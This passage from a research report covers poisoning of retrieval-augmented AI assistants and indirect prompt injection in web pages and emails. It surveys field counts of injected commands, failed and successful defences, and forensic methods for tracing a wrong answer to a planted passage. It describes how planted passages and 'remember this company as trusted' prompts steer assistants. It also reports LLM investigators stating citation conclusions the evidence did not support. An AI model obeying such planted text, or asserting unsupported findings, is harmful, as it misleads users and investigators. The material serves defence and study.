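The other two layers then failed because both evaluate the retrieved passages as a group. Passages written to support one false claim share much of their wording, so they look consistent with one another. The planted passages scored higher for consistency than the genuine ones once they made up about 21% of the results on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS MARCO. Mohanty and colleagues had expected 50% on all three. When the three models disagreed, the system discarded the passage with the lowest trust score, which was often genuine, and the models voted again on the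 rest.

In a further test, the researchers varied how many of five retrieved passages were planted. The attack succeeded 13% of the time with one planted passage, 60% with three and 99% with five. Average agreement among the models was 0.94 with no planted passages, 0.84 with three or four, and 0.96 with five. The researchers describe agreement as "anti-correlated with correctness", but the models agreed most when the passages were either all genuine or all planted. An operator who watched for disagreement would therefore see nothing unusual when all five were planted, which is when the attack succeeded most often.

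The test also favoured the defence, because the researchers labelled the planted documents as coming from an untrusted source, which lowered their provenance scores. A real attacker would try to avoid that label. But one of the ingest guard's detectors, which looks for documents with unusual vectors, was never active. It might have caught some documents that the others missed.

TriShieldRAG did worse than no defence on Natural Questions, but not on HotpotQA, so the safer conclusion is that it gave no protection. Even when nobody was attacking, it discarded a genuine document on 11 of 100 questions because the models worded the same fact differently and the system treated this as disagreement. Using models from three companies didn't make their errors independent, because all three read the same passages. Mohanty and colleagues now think RobustRAG's approach of answering from each passage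 separately is better founded.

### What monitoring of deployed systems has found

Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. It found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, all meant to make an assistant favour a business in future. Microsoft calls this "AI Recommendation Poisoning".

The prompts were usually behind a button labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saved that as a note, it could retrieve the note weeks later, when the user asked for advice. All 31 were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Free software for making such buttons is available online.

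Microsoft counted attempts but gave no success rate. It said that results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours others had reported. It advises security teams to search links for words such as "remember" and "trusted source", which would miss a prompt that made the same request in different words.

Khodayari and colleagues conducted the largest of these web surveys to publish full counts. They searched 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injected commands and found 27,860 matches. After reviewing the matches, partly by hand and partly in groups, they confirmed that 12,075, on 285 sites, were real injections. The other 57% were harmless, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Searches with two other services raised the confirmed total to 15,387, and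 54 templates accounted for 95% of these.

Most of the confirmed commands were not attempts to deceive users. The researchers sorted them by purpose, and some had more than one:

| Purpose | Commands |
| --- | --- |
| Make an AI system produce rubbish | 8,469 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 |
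| Extract secrets | 13 |

The promotional group included 540 pages with instructions for AI systems to treat the page as the authority on its subject and trust no other source.

More than half of the commands were in HTTP headers, technical information sent with a page. Many systems keep only the page's text, so their models would not receive these commands. The researchers tested 100 of the commands on 13 models, giving them the pages in four formats. The models obeyed in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate reached 8% for small models that received plain text. In six runs, a model warned about the command but still followed it.

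Google ran a similar search in 2026 on monthly Common Crawl snapshots of two to three billion pages each. It searched for known phrases, used Gemini to classify the purpose of each suspicious passage, and then had people review the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless. Google found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and attempts to keep AI agents away, along with a few commands to steal data or delete files. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no totals, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

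Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (2026) draws on data from the customers and systems of Palo Alto Networks, the security company Unit 42 belongs to. It describes 12 cases and 22 techniques. The most common aims, again given as percentages without totals, were to produce irrelevant output (28.6%), destroy data (14.2%) and get past AI content moderation (9.5%). One page advertising "military glasses" contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advert. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed reviewer.

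The surveys differ on how often the commands are hidden. Unit 42 found that 37.8% were in plain, visible text. Khodayari and colleagues found that only about 5% of the commands in ordinary page elements were visible, and an even smaller share of all commands. The surveys looked in different places, so both figures could be right, but a company that scanned only for hidden text could miss a substantial share of commands.

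Other reports describe more deliberate attacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the security company Zscaler documented two campaigns that first pushed their pages up the search rankings, evidently to get them retrieved. One page posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service.

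*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed in October. Each email had a password-protected attachment to trick the recipient and a hidden command that could make the recipient's AI assistant describe the email as urgent or legitimate. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

### What the field surveys can't count

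The web surveys by Google and by Khodayari and colleagues both began by searching for phrases typical of commands. A help page that falsely says "Customers have 90 days to return a product" contains no such phrase, and a false article like Germain's about eating hot dogs wouldn't need one. Searching for hidden text wouldn't find these pages either, because their false statements are visible. The surveys therefore don't estimate how common knowledge poisoning is, and their low counts are not evidence that it is rare.

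The same bias affects conclusions about attackers' skill, because an attacker who uses a well-known phrase is much easier to find than one who avoids it. Google judged most of the attempts it found to be unsophisticated. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reported that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint thought shared templates suggested organised tools. Google acknowledges that its search could miss uncommon wording, and Khodayari and colleagues describe their own count as a lower bound on explicit commands in text. They also point out that a site can send the command only to AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else, including the archive.

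Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, including the company files where a false returns policy would cause harm. To count false statements in those files, a researcher would need a list of the correct facts for each company. The audits of Russian propaganda could start with claims already known to be false, but their results still varied widely with the questions the auditors chose.

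## Tracing a wrong answer back to its source

An investigator who receives a complaint has an advantage over a monitoring system, because she already knows that one particular answer is wrong. In the returns example, that answer is "90 days". The company now has to establish five things:

1. Which passages did the retriever return, and which of them reached the model?
2. What did they say when she asked?
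3. Did one of them cause the answer?
4. Who wrote it, and how did it get into the corpus?
5. Which other customers received answers based on it?

Good logs show which passages the retriever returned and the text of each passage. Removal tests such as TracLLM can show whether a passage caused the answer, and the document system may have a record of who wrote it. Finding other customers who got the same wrong answer takes another search. Suppose document 905 appeared in the results for 850 questions a day and stayed in the corpus for ten days. The company has up to 8,500 answers to check, although only one person complained. It can search the answers for "90 days" if it stored them, but if it stored only document numbers, it has to generate the answers again.

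With an agent, the investigator also has to find out how the text got in. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) defines the "compromise entry point" as the function call that first brought malicious content into the application. Agent logs usually record broader steps, such as planning or recalling a note, so the investigator has to match these to calls in the code. Developers often don't log the relevant calls because they didn't foresee the attack. Repeating the request may not help much either, because randomness in model-driven software can change the result. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026), which studied the traces that the personal assistant OpenClaw leaves behind, names this randomness as a basic obstacle for investigators.

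### RAGForensics

RAGForensics needs only the question, the wrong answer and access to the corpus. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* as the first tracing system for RAG. It works with closed models because it only sends them queries. It has four steps:

1. It retrieves the top k passages for the reported question.
2. It shows a second model the question, the wrong answer and one passage at a time, and asks whether the passage tries to induce that answer.
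3. It removes every passage for which the model says yes.
4. It searches again, and repeats the process until it has k passages that the model considers innocent.

The returns assistant retrieves three passages at a time. The first search returns document 342 on packing, document 207 on receipts, and document 905, the planted page. The judging model flags 905, and it is removed. The second search returns 342, 207, and 118, the official policy. The model clears all three, so the process stops. If the attacker had planted more pages that ranked just below the top three, they would have moved up when 905 was removed, and the next round could have caught them.

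Under the prompt, the judging model must ignore its own knowledge and whether the answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues were concerned that a model might otherwise react to a false or harmful text instead of judging what the text encourages. The judge therefore checks whether a text supports the wrong answer, not whether it is part of an attack, so it might also flag the receipts page if that page mentions a 90-day warranty.

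To test RAGForensics, the researchers planted five passages per question in the corpora of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. They used two versions of PoisonedRAG and a hidden-command attack, and collected 50 wrong answers for each attack on each dataset. GPT-4o mini both answered the questions and judged the passages. RAGForensics classified 97.4% to 99.6% of the passages correctly, with a false positive rate of 0.4% to 2.7% and a false negative rate of 0% to 3.2%. When the researchers instead asked the answering model which passages it had used, it missed 17% to 33% of PoisonedRAG's passages.

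These error rates are much less of a problem after a complaint than in routine monitoring, where genuine passages vastly outnumber planted ones. In these tests, about half of the passages RAGForensics examined were planted, and each investigation involved about five genuine ones. At a rate of 2.7%, RAGForensics would wrongly flag about one genuine passage every seven investigations, which a person could easily check.

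Zhang and colleagues also tried to fool the judge by adding to each planted passage either a sentence claiming that the passage would lead to the correct answer or the correct answer itself. RAGForensics still missed no more than 4.7% of the planted passages in any test.

Removing the flagged passages eliminated the attacker's answer on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, but it still appeared in 6% to 12% of cases on HotpotQA. Even after the removal, the system answered only 52% to 56% of the questions in Natural Questions correctly. Deleting a false page doesn't guarantee that the retriever will find a true one, so the company should run the customer's question again before it closes the case.

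RAGForensics is cheap to run. A later paper by most of the same researchers reports that it costs about as much as their newer method, which took about two seconds and at most $0.0004 per complaint on a server with eight graphics processors. In *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) reran RAGForensics with three small open models as judges. It took 5 to 17 seconds per question and detected 85% to 99% of the attacks.

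### How RAGOrigin scores responsibility

RAGForensics works only if the judge can see a connection between a passage and the wrong answer. This is harder when the "answer" is a refusal. The newer method, RAGOrigin, instead measures several properties of each passage. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Who Taught the Lie?*

To narrow the search, RAGOrigin first ranks the corpus by similarity to the question and works down the ranking in groups of five passages. For each group, the model answers the question from those five passages alone, and another model checks whether the answer matches the reported wrong one. The search stops when at least half of the groups have failed to produce the wrong answer. If all the planted passages are in the first group, the second group fails and the search stops at ten passages. If the first three groups produce the wrong answer and the next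 three don't, the search covers 30. Searching beyond the top five catches planted passages that would otherwise move into the top five once the ones above them were removed.

It then gives each of these passages three scores:

- **Similarity** is the retriever's own measure of how close the passage is to the question.
- **Relevance** is the average log probability that a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, assigns to the words of the question after reading the passage.
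- **Influence** is the average log probability that the same model assigns to the wrong answer when this passage is the only one in its context.

The three scores use different scales, so RAGOrigin standardises them before averaging:

responsibility(T) = [z(similarity) + z(relevance) + z(influence)] / 3

Here z is the passage's score minus the average score of all the candidates, divided by the standard deviation of those scores. A passage with a z of 1 scores one standard deviation above average.

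Finally, a standard algorithm called k-means splits the passages into two groups by score, and RAGOrigin treats the higher-scoring group as planted. If four passages scored 1.2, 1.0, −1.0 and −1.2, it would flag the first two. The operator doesn't have to choose a threshold or know how many passages the attacker planted. But k-means produces two groups even if every passage is genuine, so the operator needs other evidence that an attack took place.

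### RAGOrigin compared with RAGForensics

Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on nine attacks and five datasets, using 100 wrong answers for each combination. On the five attacks that aimed for a false answer, both methods found nearly every planted passage. On Natural Questions, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged 0% to 3% of genuine passages and RAGForensics 4% to 5%. The large difference was on the four attacks that aimed for a refusal. The table gives the results on Natural Questions, with PoisonedRAG as an example of a false-answer attack:

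| Attack | Planted passages missed by RAGForensics | Missed by RAGOrigin | Attack success after RAGForensics' removals | After RAGOrigin's removals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PoisonedRAG | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Jamming | 61% | 0% | 68% | 0% |
| BadRAG, a trigger attack | 79% | 0% | 78% | 0% |
| Phantom | 79% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| AgentPoison | 80% | 0% | 93% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues think instructions in the planted texts misled the judging model. RAGOrigin doesn't prompt a model to judge a passage, so such instructions have less to influence. However, all four attacks used the same refusal sentence as their target, and real refusals vary much more in wording.

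RAGOrigin's near-perfect results may also depend on the wording of the planted text. Two of its three scores measure how closely a passage matches the question, and the standard PoisonedRAG passages begin with a copy of the question. A model can easily predict a question it has just read in the passage, so these passages get a high relevance score almost automatically. In another test, pairs of planted passages produced the false answer only when both were present, which should defeat a method that measures influence one passage at a time. RAGOrigin still classified 96% to 100% of the passages correctly, but each planted passage again began with the question. If an attacker instead changed "30" to "90" on the official policy page, the page would be just as similar to the question as before, and only the influence score would point to the edit.

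### Errors and reports that mislead the investigator

A wrong answer may come from the model itself. To check for this, RAGForensics removes the flagged passages and runs the question again. If the wrong answer remains, it rules out an attack as the cause. RAGOrigin runs the question without any passages and attributes the error to the model if the same wrong answer appears. In a test with 100 ordinary errors from each dataset, RAGOrigin's check identified 97% of them as unrelated to poisoning.

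Neither check distinguishes an outdated page from a planted one. If the 90 days came from an old policy page, the model probably wouldn't give that answer without it, and removing the page would correct the answer, so both checks would indicate an attack. This does little harm if the company only wants to know which page to delete, but it could lead the company to falsely accuse the employee who wrote the page.

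An attacker could also use tracing to attack the corpus by reporting the correct answer, "30 days", as an error. The tracing method would identify document 118, the official policy, as the source, and an automatic clean-up would delete it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that RAGOrigin is vulnerable to such false reports and recommend that a person check them.

### Replaying the original prompt

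Both methods search the corpus as it is when the investigation begins. Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin on a corpus that had changed since the wrong answer. They added ten relevant texts per question but left the planted passages in place, and accuracy stayed at 98% or more. If the attacker has already changed document 118 back to 30 days, neither method can find the text that caused the answer.

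*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) avoids this problem by saving the complete prompt for every question, including the exact passages. After a complaint, the system hides parts of the saved prompt and has the model answer again. It first hides the wrong answer wherever it appears in the highest-ranked passage. If that makes no difference, it hides whole passages, then sentences within the most influential passage, then phrases. It can halve the most influential phrase up to six times to find the smallest piece of text that affects the answer.

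This precision is useful when the attacker has edited a genuine page. RAGForensics and RAGOrigin flag whole passages, so removing what they flag could delete the rest of the returns policy along with the false number. On Natural Questions, averaged over six models, 93% to 98% of the text that each of them flagged lay outside the planted claim, depending on the attack. For Cui and Liu's system, the figure was 0.3% to 13% on Natural Questions and up to 23% on MS MARCO. These tests covered cases where the wrong answer matched a false claim in a planted passage, so they don't measure how well the system traces refusals.

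### When the log lacks the link

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 90 studies, that a detailed log can still lack the evidence for a particular conclusion. Suppose the assistant's log shows that it cited "source 2" for its answer. The planted page and the receipts page, with its 90-day warranty, were both retrieved and both contain the words "90 days", so a text search can't show which one the assistant cited. The investigator needs a record that links "source 2" to a particular document.

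In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that link is missing, using 64 saved actions by agents in AgentDojo's simulated bank. In one, an agent read a bill, sent money to the account number on it and recorded "in-3" as the basis for the payment. The account number appears in the bill, but only a separate table shows that "in-3" refers to the bill. The researchers asked two language models acting as investigators, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which earlier records contained the value the agent had used and which of those records it had cited.

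The first study varied how much of the record each model received. Adding the agent's own explanation to the log of its tool calls didn't help the models find where a value had appeared. Luna was right in 60 of 64 cases without the explanation and 55 with it, while Sonnet was right in 64 without it and 63 with it. The explanation also led the models to draw conclusions about citations without the table, Luna in 27 of the 64 cases and Sonnet in 28.

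The second study withheld or supplied the table of links. In 28 cases, nobody could establish what the agent had cited without it, so the right response was to say that the evidence was insufficient:

| Response in the 28 cases | Luna | Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without links: said the evidence was insufficient | 7 | 2 |
| Without links: drew an unsupported conclusion | 21 | 26 |
| Unsupported conclusions that happened to be right | 12 | 22 |
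| With links: drew a correct, supported conclusion | 21 | 24 |
| With links: drew an unsupported conclusion | 5 | 4 |

Sonnet found every record containing the relevant value in all 64 cases, but it guessed which one the agent had cited, usually correctly. A company that checked only whether the conclusions were true would have rated Sonnet highly and been unprepared for the four wrong guesses. Comparing the two models wouldn't have solved this, because without the links they made the same unsupported but correct guess in 11 cases.

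Even with the links supplied, each model gave 12 to 16 wrong or unjustified answers about citations across all 64 cases, depending on the condition. A simple program that matched the text and looked up the links made no such errors, so a company should use ordinary software for this step and keep the language model for questions that need interpretation.

Yun and colleagues deliberately removed the links, so the study doesn't show how often they are missing in practice, and it involved no human investigators. Even a complete table shows only which record the agent reported using, not which one influenced it. No table can recover a source that the software never logged, as happened with Microsoft's Copilot.

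### What a preserved copy of the corpus would solve

If the company keeps every version of each passage with its dates, an investigator can restore the corpus as it was when the customer asked her question. The investigator can see that the figure in document 118 was 90 days that morning, even if it is 30 now, and run RAGForensics or a removal test on the old text. Rerunning other customers' questions from the same period can also reveal wrong answers that nobody reported. Weekly copies are less useful because they may miss a change that an attacker makes on Tuesday and reverses on Thursday.

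The company also needs the same model, instructions and search settings to reproduce the old answer, and even then the model may word it differently.

Even with a preserved copy, somebody has to notice the error before it can be traced. If the customer asked about returns on the day she bought the product, the shop had no reason to refuse her until day 31, and by then the logs may no longer include her question. Customers who return their products within 30 days never learn that the assistant misinformed them, and a customer the shop refuses may not think of the refusal as an error worth reporting.

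Chen and colleagues tried to remove the need for a complaint. Their system, TRACE, looks for words that strongly influence the model in several retrieved passages, since planted passages usually repeat the same false answer. At a balanced setting, it detected about 88% of attacks but also flagged 13% of clean search results. That rose to 39% when at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, because genuine sources that agree also repeat the same words. An operator who used it on every question would again face many false alarms.

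The preserved text also can't show why someone wrote it. Document 905 could be the work of an attacker or of an employee who misread a memo. To tell which, the investigator would have to look at the account's other edits and ask the account's owner about the page.
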